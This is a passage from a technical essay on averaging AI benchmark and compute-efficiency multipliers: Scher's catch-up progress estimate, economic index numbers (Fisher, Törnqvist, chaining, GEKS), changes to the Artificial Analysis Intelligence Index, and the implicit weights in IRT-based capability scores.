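| Arithmetic mean multiplier, P as reference | 0.53 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Harmonic mean multiplier, old method as reference | 1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean multiplier, P as reference | 0.12 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean multiplier, old method as reference | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric mean multiplier, P as reference | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

P has a higher arithmetic mean than Q when the old method is the reference, but a lower one when P is the reference. The harmonic means have the opposite order in each case, and the geometric means are equal in both.

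Smith's objection also applies here, because a developer that trains one specialist for each skill would need less than half as much compute with Q as with P. The tie is correct only for someone who trains coding specialists four times as often as recall specialists. Smith's remedy works too. If we weight the harmonic mean by the reference method's shares of compute, Q beats P by a factor of 17/8, or about 2.1, whichever method is the reference. The reversals come from keeping equal weights while changing the reference, so they affect unweighted averages of ratios but not totals.

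Smith's rule is better when costs add up and the bundle is known. Usually neither condition holds for a general-purpose model, and the geometric mean then at least gives an answer that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reference. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean for software patches for the same reason, since none of its solutions is a natural reference. Related work that measures speedups against a fixed expert solution usually takes the harmonic mean.

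Consistency doesn't determine the weights. Splitting coding into two benchmarks, each with a multiplier of 16, would raise the equally weighted geometric mean from 4 to 5.7, even though no model has changed.

### Averaging catch-up rates

The widely quoted estimate of 60× per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an average of this kind. It averages over levels of one composite score, whereas the examples above average over skills. The arithmetic is the same because the compute needed to reach each level fell at its own rate.

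Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He used only the models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". For each of 13 levels, from 5 to 65 in steps of 5, he kept every model that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. A slope of 1 means the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, and a slope of 2 means a hundredfold.

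| Level | Models on the fitted line | Period covered | Yearly multiplier | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 15.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70.0 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 10.9 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 16.6 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 25.9 | 8 |
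| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16.5 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 29,985 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | Sep 2025 | none | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by his own judgment. He thought that higher levels matter more in general, and he gave levels 5 and 10 less weight than levels 15 to 45. The lowest levels are also missing data. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass levels 5, 10 and 15, but weaker and cheaper models had already passed at least level 5, so the lines for these levels start too high and fall too steeply. Scher gave the top four levels no weight because the data for each covered only a few weeks and one or two models.

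He averaged slopes on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the yearly multipliers. The result is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60. The next table gives the other averages of the same multipliers and also covers his stricter and looser selections of models. Its third column of figures drops level 45 from the main selection.

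| Average | "Confident" estimates only | Main selection | Main selection without level 45 | All estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 5.3 | 10 | 9.3 | 30 |
| Median | 13 | 16 | 16 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 20 | 30 | 16 | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1,650 | 2,532 | 36 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Geometric mean, Scher's weights | 47 | 57 | 25 | 55 |

In the main selection, the arithmetic mean is 250 times the harmonic mean. Level 45 alone accounts for 99% of the sum in the arithmetic mean. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that nobody found an order-of-magnitude efficiency gain in that week. If Anthropic had released its model first, Grok 3 would not be on the line, and the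 multiplier would be about 3,300 instead of 29,985.

Extrapolating from short periods makes such accidents worse. The line for level 45 falls roughly 300-fold in under seven months, which becomes 30,000-fold when extended to a full year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which implies a yearly rate of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million. The arithmetic mean of all the estimates, 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, is so large for the same reason. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would within a year need less computation than a laptop does in a second.

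The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because it is sensitive to small multipliers. Level 50 has a multiplier of 2.1, based on two models released five weeks apart, and accounts for 40% of the sum of reciprocals. Without it, the harmonic mean rises from 10 to 15.

Errors of this kind are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where Scher fitted his lines, which is a good reason to average there. If every level had the same true rate, and each measured slope had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the arithmetic mean of many levels would overstate the true rate about 14-fold, the harmonic mean would understate it by the same factor, and the geometric mean and the median would be right. But a geometric mean of only 12 values is still sensitive to one extreme slope. Removing level 45 lowers it from 30 to 16, while the median hardly changes.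 Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as an obviously dubious outlier and also prefers the median.

Scher's weighted figure varies less across the three selections, from 47 to 57, but mostly because his weights exclude the levels that go wrong in the looser one. Level 45 keeps a normal weight, and without that level the figure would be 25. The estimate is already used in policy work. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress, and the upper end depends on giving level 45 the same weight as level 40.

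### Are the rates too unstable to use?

When Scher published the analysis, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the results, because their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, he expected Scher's method to roughly reproduce earlier, lower estimates. He also thought the spread of the results discredited the method. The multiplier can't be less than 1, because the compute needed to reach a given level can't rise over time. The results ranged from near that minimum, at 1.15, to 19,400 in the "confident" selection, and up to 2.65 × 10<sup>16</sup> with Grok 4 included.

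Scher answered the first objection with a leave-one-out test. For each level, he removed one model at a time, redetermined which models belonged on the line, and refitted it. Llama 3.1-405B wasn't the most influential model at the one level where it appeared. The line at level 45 stayed steep without Grok 3, and at levels 30, 35 and 40, where neither model appears, the rate was still 17 to 26 times a year. When he reran the whole analysis without either model, the weighted geometric mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

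Shah conceded that his claim about the two models was wrong. He still thought it significant that a single model, Grok 3, could move the weighted figure that much, and he preferred the median because it is more robust to outliers. He also stood by his second objection, that the results span a very wide range and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. He agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

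In Scher's leave-one-out tests, removing any one model leaves the rate at about 7 times a year or higher at eight of the nine levels. The finding that catch-up is much faster than 3 times a year therefore doesn't depend on one unusual model. The upper end is far less certain. At level 40, removing one model can raise the rate from 17 to about 17,000. At level 10, where only three models lie on the line, the rate can be anywhere from 1.15 to 10,000,000, depending on which one Scher removes.

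*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had tried a similar method and found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. It called the method "quite unreliable" and put the results in an appendix, partly for lack of data. Scher objected that the paper's preferred method uses even less data, from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Shah replied that the main evidence against the method was the width of the range, not the small sample.

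As a check without averaging, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and took about an eleventh of the compute to train. That implies training compute efficiency improved by a factor of more than 45 a year. However, this is one pair, which Scher picked partly because he expected a large difference in compute, and the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to answer the same benchmarks.

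Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20 times a year, not 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He and Shah predicted how much compute would be needed by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a 20-fold fall, and Shah's was 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a 13-fold fall. These two forecasts are much closer to each other than the harmonic and arithmetic means of Scher's table are.

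## Fixed and updated weights over time

The formulas in the previous section compare two dates using one set of weights. Forecasts of AI progress often cover several years, during which users find new uses for models and developers train for different skills. If an index keeps its original weights, it ends up reflecting outdated uses, but updating the weights can make it rise faster than every skill in it. Economists encountered both problems when measuring prices and output.

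### Four formulas for two dates

Return to the developer that trains a separate specialist model for each skill, so that compute adds up. Let c<sub>i</sub> be the compute that one run needs to reach the fixed level of skill i, and q<sub>i</sub> the number of such runs. The superscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new dates. The Laspeyres multiplier is the saving on the old bundle of runs, and the Paasche multiplier is the saving on the new bundle:

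$$M_L=\frac{\sum_i c_i^0 q_i^0}{\sum_i c_i^1 q_i^0},\qquad M_P=\frac{\sum_i c_i^0 q_i^1}{\sum_i c_i^1 q_i^1}.$$

Price statisticians use the reciprocals. Two further formulas use both bundles. With s<sub>i</sub> as skill i's share of total compute at each date, they are the Fisher and Törnqvist multipliers:

$$M_F=\sqrt{M_L M_P},\qquad M_T=\prod_i m_i^{(s_i^0+s_i^1)/2}.$$

The Fisher index is named after the American economist Irving Fisher. The Törnqvist index is a geometric mean whose weights are the averages of the old and new shares.

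Suppose the developer used to train one specialist each for coding, mathematics and recall. After the new method makes coding and mathematics specialists cheaper to train, the developer trains eight for coding, two for mathematics and one for recall.

| Compute (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | Coding | Mathematics | Recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bundle (1, 1, 1), old method | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
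| Old bundle, new method | 1 | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| New bundle (8, 2, 1), old method | 128 | 32 | 16 | 176 |
| New bundle, new method | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The Laspeyres multiplier is 48/21, or 2.3, and the Paasche multiplier is 176/32, or 5.5. The Paasche figure is larger because the developer now does more of the tasks with the largest gains. The Fisher multiplier is 3.5 and the Törnqvist multiplier is 3.4.

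Erwin Diewert gave the main argument for the last two formulas in 1976. He called an index exact for a valuation if it gives the true combined multiplier for a user who has that valuation and always satisfies it with the least compute. The Laspeyres and Paasche formulas are exact for someone who never substitutes one skill for another, and a geometric mean with constant weights is exact for someone whose compute shares never change. Both cases assume we already know how users substitute. Diewert looked for indexes that are exact for a flexible valuation, which has enough free parameters to match the slopes and curvature of any smooth homothetic valuation near a given point. He called such indexes superlative, and both Fisher's and Törnqvist's qualify. A statistician who uses either doesn't have to estimate the valuation, because the shares before and after the change already reflect how people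 substituted.

Superlative indexes also tend to agree with one another. Here they differ by about 5%, although the multipliers range from 1 to 16. (Robert Hill later showed that some less common members of the family can differ widely.)

Diewert's theorem requires shares that come from cost-minimising choices, under a valuation that stays the same at both dates. A developer of one general-purpose model has no such shares. An analyst can choose weights by judgment and average the old and new ones, but the result is an ordinary weighted geometric mean that the theorem does not justify.

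### Chaining and the 1996 change to US GDP

Over a longer period, an analyst can use a fixed-base index, which compares every year with one base year, or a chained index, which compares each year with the one before and multiplies the results together. The United States changed from a fixed-base index to a chained index because of computers.

Until January 1996, the headline measure of US real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) valued every year's production at 1987 prices. The price of a given amount of computing power was falling very fast, and firms were buying far more computers. At 1987 prices, each new computer counted for many times what its buyer had paid.

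A simplified example shows the size of the effect. In the base year, an economy produces $10 billion of computers and $990 billion of everything else. Some years later, computers cost a tenth as much, the economy produces 20 times as many, and other output has grown by 20%. At base-year prices, computer output is now worth $200 billion and total output has grown 39%. At the latest prices, computer output is worth $20 billion and total output has grown 22%. The Fisher index gives 30%.

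The gap widens as the base year gets older. Karl Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated that US output in 1998 grew 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Moving the base year forward every few years didn't solve the problem, because each move changed the growth rates of earlier decades. A fixed-price measure undervalues computers in years before the base year, so it understates growth in those years.

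The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the figures, therefore switched to a chained Fisher index. It calculates growth between adjacent years at each year's prices, takes the geometric mean of the two results, and multiplies the yearly means together. The drawback is that the chained figures for parts of the economy no longer add up to the chained total.

An AI index faces a similar problem. Weights fixed in 2020 would give little or no weight to skills such as operating a computer unaided, while today's weights would score 2020 models almost entirely on tasks that nobody asked them to do at the time. Chaining seems to avoid both errors.

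### Recall in one year, coding in the next

Chaining can give badly wrong results with two skills over two years. Suppose the compute needed for factual recall falls 4-fold in year one, with no change in coding. In year two, the compute needed for coding falls 9-fold, with no change in recall. Meanwhile, users shift from looking things up to writing software, so the weights move from 0.8 for recall and 0.2 for coding in year one to 0.2 for recall and 0.8 for coding in year two.

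| Geometric index over both years | Calculation | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| First-year weights throughout | 4<sup>0.8</sup> × 9<sup>0.2</sup> | 4.7 |
| Second-year weights throughout | 4<sup>0.2</sup> × 9<sup>0.8</sup> | 7.7 |
| Chained | 4<sup>0.8</sup> × 9<sup>0.8</sup> | 17.6 |

The chained figure of 17.6 is almost twice the gain in coding and more than four times the gain in recall. Any fixed set of weights would put the combined multiplier between 4 and 9, so no user with stable preferences could agree that the methods have improved 17.6-fold. The chained index is so high because each skill had a weight of 0.8 in the year it improved.

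Reversing the order of the gains changes the chained index, even though both histories begin and end with identical methods. If coding had gained 9-fold in year one and recall 4-fold in year two, with the same change in weights, the index would be 9<sup>0.2</sup> × 4<sup>0.2</sup>, or 2.0. The two fixed-weight indexes give 4.7 and 7.7 in either order.

### The Divisia index and Hulten's condition

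Updating the weights more often seems a natural remedy, and the limit of that process is an index that François Divisia proposed in the 1920s. Its weights change continuously:

$$\ln I=\int \sum_i s_i(t)\,\frac{d\ln m_i(t)}{dt}\,dt.$$

At each moment, the index grows at the weighted average of the skills' growth rates. A chained index with short steps approximates it.

In general, the integral depends on the route between the start and the finish as well as on the two end points. Charles Hulten showed in 1973 that for it to depend only on the end points, the weights must come from one unchanging, homothetic valuation W, so that each weight equals the percentage rise in W that follows from a 1% rise in that skill's multiplier. The sum inside the integral is then the growth rate of W, and the index equals W at the end divided by W at the start.

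Whether the example meets Hulten's condition depends on why the weights changed. Suppose users care most about whichever skill is weakest, and their valuation is the power mean with p = −2, starting with weights of 0.8 for recall and 0.2 for coding:

$$W=\left(0.8\,m_{\text{recall}}^{-2}+0.2\,m_{\text{coding}}^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

As recall improves 4-fold, its weight in this formula falls from 0.8 to 0.2, as in the example. Users' preferences don't change, and recall matters less only because it is no longer the weak point. The combined multiplier is 2 after the first year and 4.4 after the second, and the total would still be 4.4 if the gains came in the other order. The chained index gives 17.6 because it keeps recall's weight at 0.8 for a whole year, even though the weight falls during that year. Updating the weights monthly would remove most of the error.

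If the weights moved because users took up programming for unrelated reasons, the continuous index also gives 17.6, and shorter steps make no difference. Real GDP is closer to the first case, since most of the fall in the weight of each computer came from its falling price. For AI, new products and customers change what people use models for, so at least part of the shift in weights is probably of the second kind.

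### Chain drift and multilateral indexes

A chained index can also rise when every skill ends up back where it started, which economists call chain drift. Suppose recall improves 4-fold in year one, when its weight is 0.8, and loses the whole gain in year two, when its weight is 0.2, while other skills stay the same. The index ends at 4<sup>0.8</sup> × (1/4)<sup>0.2</sup> = 4<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 2.3 times its starting value. Five such cycles would multiply it by 64.

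A developer's successive methods can lose earlier gains in this way. For example, a developer might adopt training data that improves coding but worsens recall, and later return to the old mix. Noisy measurement has the same effect as a real reversal.

Price statisticians found chain drift in supermarket checkout data. Shoppers stock up when detergent is on sale and buy little when the price goes back up, so a weekly chained index gives the fall in price more weight than the rise and drifts downward. The usual advice is to chain when prices and quantities follow steady trends, as computer prices did, and to compare the end points directly when prices and quantities go up and down.

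Multilateral methods use every pair of dates instead of only the adjacent ones. The best known is GEKS, after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, who developed it to compare many countries at once. For K dates it starts with a superlative index I between each pair. It then compares dates a and b through every possible intermediate date k and takes the geometric mean:

$$\text{GEKS}_{ab}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(I_{ak}\times I_{kb}\right)^{1/K}.$$

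By design, going from a to b and then from b to c always gives the same answer as going from a to c directly. To apply the method here, we need weights for dates instead of years. Suppose recall's weight is 0.9 at the start, 0.5 after one year and 0.1 after two, and the rest goes to coding. The Törnqvist weights on recall are then 0.7 for the first year, 0.3 for the second and 0.5 for the direct comparison.

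| History | Chained Törnqvist | Direct Törnqvist | GEKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gains 4×, then coding gains 9× | 12.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Recall gains 4×, then loses it | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

GEKS brings the first result back between 4 and 9, but still leaves a spurious gain of 20% in the second. Adding a date also changes all the earlier figures, which is awkward for an agency that can't revise its published inflation rate. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which adopted a GEKS method for scanner data in 2017, deals with this by calculating the index over a moving window and joining each new result to the published series. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) also uses rolling windows to estimate quality-adjusted prices for AI services.

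### Do gains in different years compound?

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commentator on AI scaling, has argued that the usual way of describing algorithmic progress makes the same error as in the 17.6 example. He imagined a farm whose apple harvest grows tenfold in 2022, whose orange harvest grows tenfold in 2023 and whose pear harvest grows tenfold in 2024. If all three gains last, the total harvest has grown tenfold, but a chained index that each year puts all its weight on whatever improved that year would show a thousandfold increase.

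Nesov thinks something similar happens in AI, because most improvements apply only to what matters around the time they appear. Better filtering of pretraining data, for instance, stops helping when larger models need more data than the filters let through. Post-training data that raises a small model's benchmark scores may add little to a later, stronger model. Price-performance of computer hardware does compound from year to year, and he would separate the few algorithmic gains that also compound from the temporary ones. As an example of a lasting gain, he cited a comparison in which an improved transformer had an advantage of about 5 times over the original design after six years, or about 31% a year. Progress of 3 times a year would give a factor of 729 over the same period.

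Another participant replied that most improvements still help at larger scales, citing the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the Chinchilla recipe and reinforcement learning for reasoning. They also pointed to Epoch AI's direct comparisons over periods of more than a year, two of which showed gains of about 4x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives each side some support. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but the gains from later improvements didn't multiply.

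Nesov counts an old improvement toward the frontier only if it still applies to frontier models and helps on benchmarks relevant to them. In an index, this means weighting all past gains by current uses. The software writers in the second year of the example would use weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for both years and get 7.7. This is a sound measure of how much better today's methods are for today's work, and a better starting point for a forecast than 17.6, which mixes the priorities of two groups of users.

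A related proposal, made in a discussion of limits on AI training, is to measure algorithmic improvement with a basket of benchmarks, the way statistical agencies measure inflation. The basket would keep changing to reflect what people currently use the best systems for. A regulator would limit training compute directly and adjust the limit as the index rose, so that better methods didn't make the limit meaningless.

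Updating the basket keeps each year's adjustment relevant, but it means the regulator is applying a chained index. In the example, the regulator would cut the limit by a factor of 3.0 in the first year and 5.8 in the second, or 17.6 in all. If the multipliers hold at the smaller scale, a developer at the new limit would have 4/17.6, or 23%, of its original effective compute for recall and 9/17.6, or 51%, for coding. A rule meant to offset progress would therefore have made the permitted models worse at both. The regulator could avoid this by recalculating the limit each year from the original date, using one set of weights for the whole period.

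The proposer identified another weakness, that developers would have an incentive to move into fields the basket doesn't cover. The proposer suggested testing existing large language models on a benchmark for the new field and initially capping specialised systems at that level. The cap would then rise at the same percentage rate as the rest of the basket. Price statisticians face the same difficulty with new products, which have no earlier price to compare with. The US consumer price index didn't include mobile phones until 1998, about 15 years after they went on sale, so it missed the years when their price fell most.

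### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, has published one such basket of benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, since January 2024. The index, which Scher used to measure capability, is a weighted arithmetic average of benchmark scores. Its contents have changed repeatedly, especially in 2026.

| Version | In use | Benchmarks added or upgraded | Benchmarks removed or replaced |
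|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | August 2025 | AA-LCR | none |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | none |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
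| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September to October 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0 | October to November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 hard subset, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

Most of the removed benchmarks were dropped because every leading model nearly completed them, so they no longer separated the models. Testers call this saturation. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it as the reason for dropping IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June. VentureBeat reported at the time that three benchmarks left out of version 4.0 had long featured in AI companies' marketing. Gaming was also a concern, so 60% of the weight in version 5 is on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't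 train on (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

When it released version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches, but had then decided that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

The weights changed along with the contents. The next table gives them as percentages for three versions from June, September and October 2026.

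| Benchmark | What it tests | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 14 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | – | 10 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | – |
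| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 16 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The same, with newer tasks | – | 10 | 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes to real projects | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6 | 10 | – |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | The hardest of the revised questions | – | – | 10 |
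| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 12 | 10 | – |
| HLE-Diamond | A refined version of the same exam | – | – | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and avoiding false answers | 12 | 15 | – |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | The same, with revised questions | – | – | 15 |

No benchmark in version 4.1 remains unchanged in version 5.0, which came out about four months later. Even between 4.3 and 5.0, released roughly a month apart, unchanged benchmarks make up only 35% of the weight in 5.0. Version 5 groups its benchmarks into knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each group 25% of the weight.

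Artificial Analysis doesn't put the versions of its Intelligence Index on a common scale, and harder tests bring every score down. The analyst datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the best models had clearly improved. One version change lowered published scores by 30% on average and by as much as 50% for one model. Raschka (2026), who uses the index in a catalogue of model designs, therefore stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and ranks models by one or the other.

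Statistical agencies would splice the two series by scoring the same models on both baskets and using the ratio as a conversion factor, but the ratio differs between models. The best model with downloadable weights was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and is 12 points behind in version 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 58, and the best open model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its weights are still unreleased. Three science and knowledge benchmarks added in version 5 (Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and the CritPt hard subset) account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which both versions include, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model. Matching the leaders' scores in the splice would therefore make the open models appear to have fallen behind in a month, while matching the open models' scores would make the leaders appear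 to have jumped ahead.

Scores can also change while the list of benchmarks stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some answers and moved one benchmark to a newer release, and scores rose slightly. AA-Briefcase, which carries 15% of the weight, uses a chess-style Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the index. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins, and it may change the conversion as models improve.

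These changes affect Scher and Shah's forecasts about matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on version 3.0. By the time the forecasts came due in September 2026, version 4.3 had replaced version 3.0, and on version 5 even the leading model scores below 65. To settle the forecasts, someone has to run newer models on the 2025 benchmarks or DeepSeek's model on the new ones, and the two tests may rank the models differently.

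The analyst datamager built a continuous scale from the same data by fixing the scores of old models. When all models do badly on a new benchmark, the low scores count as evidence of the benchmark's difficulty and don't change earlier ratings. OpenAI's o1 gets 1,200 for December 2024, GPT-5 gets 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 1,900, so the top score on this scale rises over the period in which the published top score fell. Because the rule fixes old scores, their stability isn't evidence that it works. Scoring the old models again on a new set of benchmarks was a better test, and the results were within 1% of the originals. However, tests from 2025 determine the distance from o1 to GPT-5, and tests from 2026 determine much of the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two sets of tests measure different skills, adding the distances raises Nesov's objection again.

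Artificial Analysis launched its own continuous scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5, and now uses it instead of the Intelligence Index to chart capability over time. The Progress Index is a latent capability score, which a statistical model infers from results on many benchmarks. Such scores have no published version weights to compare, and the weights can shift unannounced whenever the publisher refits the model to new results, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

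## Letting benchmark data choose the weights

Scher and Artificial Analysis chose their weights by judgment, which others can dispute. A latent capability score is an estimate of one hidden quantity, a model's general capability, which is assumed to drive its results on every benchmark. Nobody decides how much coding should count, but the estimation procedure still gives every benchmark a weight, and we can derive the weights from its formula.

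### Item response theory

The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to AI models, with a whole benchmark in place of each question:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

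C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model m, D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Discrimination determines how quickly the score changes around that point. On Epoch AI's scale, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

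The procedure estimates all three sets of numbers from the scores alone. Suppose every slope is 1, and model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a newer one. The formula then places A 2 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the newer one, so the newer one is 3 units harder. Model B was tested only on the newer benchmark and scored 73%, which places it 1 unit above that benchmark and 2 units above A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the old benchmark. The procedure can also compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other results link them.

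*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Its 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores because they do little to link the benchmarks. They then used least squares to find the values of C, D and α that minimized the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

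The scores can't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper set the origin and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning, 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The *Changelog* of the NCRI, another index built on IRT, lists GPT-6 Astra at 195.5 in one release and 159.0 in a later one because the scale changed between them.

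### The hidden weights

To find the weights, take one model and hold the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. Write y<sub>b</sub> for the model's actual score on benchmark b and p<sub>b</sub> for the score that the formula predicts. Least squares chooses the C that minimises the sum of (y<sub>b</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>)². The logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p) where its height is p, so setting the derivative to zero (and ignoring the small penalty) gives

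$$\sum_b v_b\,(y_b-p_b)=0,\qquad v_b=\alpha_b\,p_b(1-p_b).$$

The number v<sub>b</sub> is the slope of benchmark b's curve at this model's capability. If the model gains a point on benchmark b, the estimate C rises in proportion to v<sub>b</sub>.

The same condition can be written as an average. Let C<sub>b</sub> be the capability that benchmark b alone would imply, meaning the point where its curve passes through the actual score. When the benchmarks roughly agree, y<sub>b</sub> − p<sub>b</sub> is close to v<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>b</sub> − C), and so

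$$C\approx\frac{\sum_b v_b^2\,C_b}{\sum_b v_b^2}.$$

A latent capability score is therefore approximately a weighted average, with weights proportional to the square of the steepness. The factor p(1 − p) in the steepness is 0.25 for a score of 50%, 0.09 for 90% and about 0.01 for 99%. After squaring, a benchmark on which the model scores 99% has about 1/640 of the weight of an equally discriminating benchmark on which it scores 50%. A benchmark that the model almost completely fails also gets very little weight.

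The next table applies this formula to WeirdML and ARC-AGI, as if they were the only two benchmarks in the index.

| Capability of the model (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Weight on WeirdML | Weight on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 18% | 82% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 72% | 28% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% | 98% | 2% |

ARC-AGI gets most of the weight while models are close to its difficulty, and almost none once they master it. Neither benchmark changes between the rows, but each model has its own weights, so a comparison between a model at 145 and one at 170 relies on ARC-AGI for the first and on WeirdML for the second. In this respect the index resembles a chained index.

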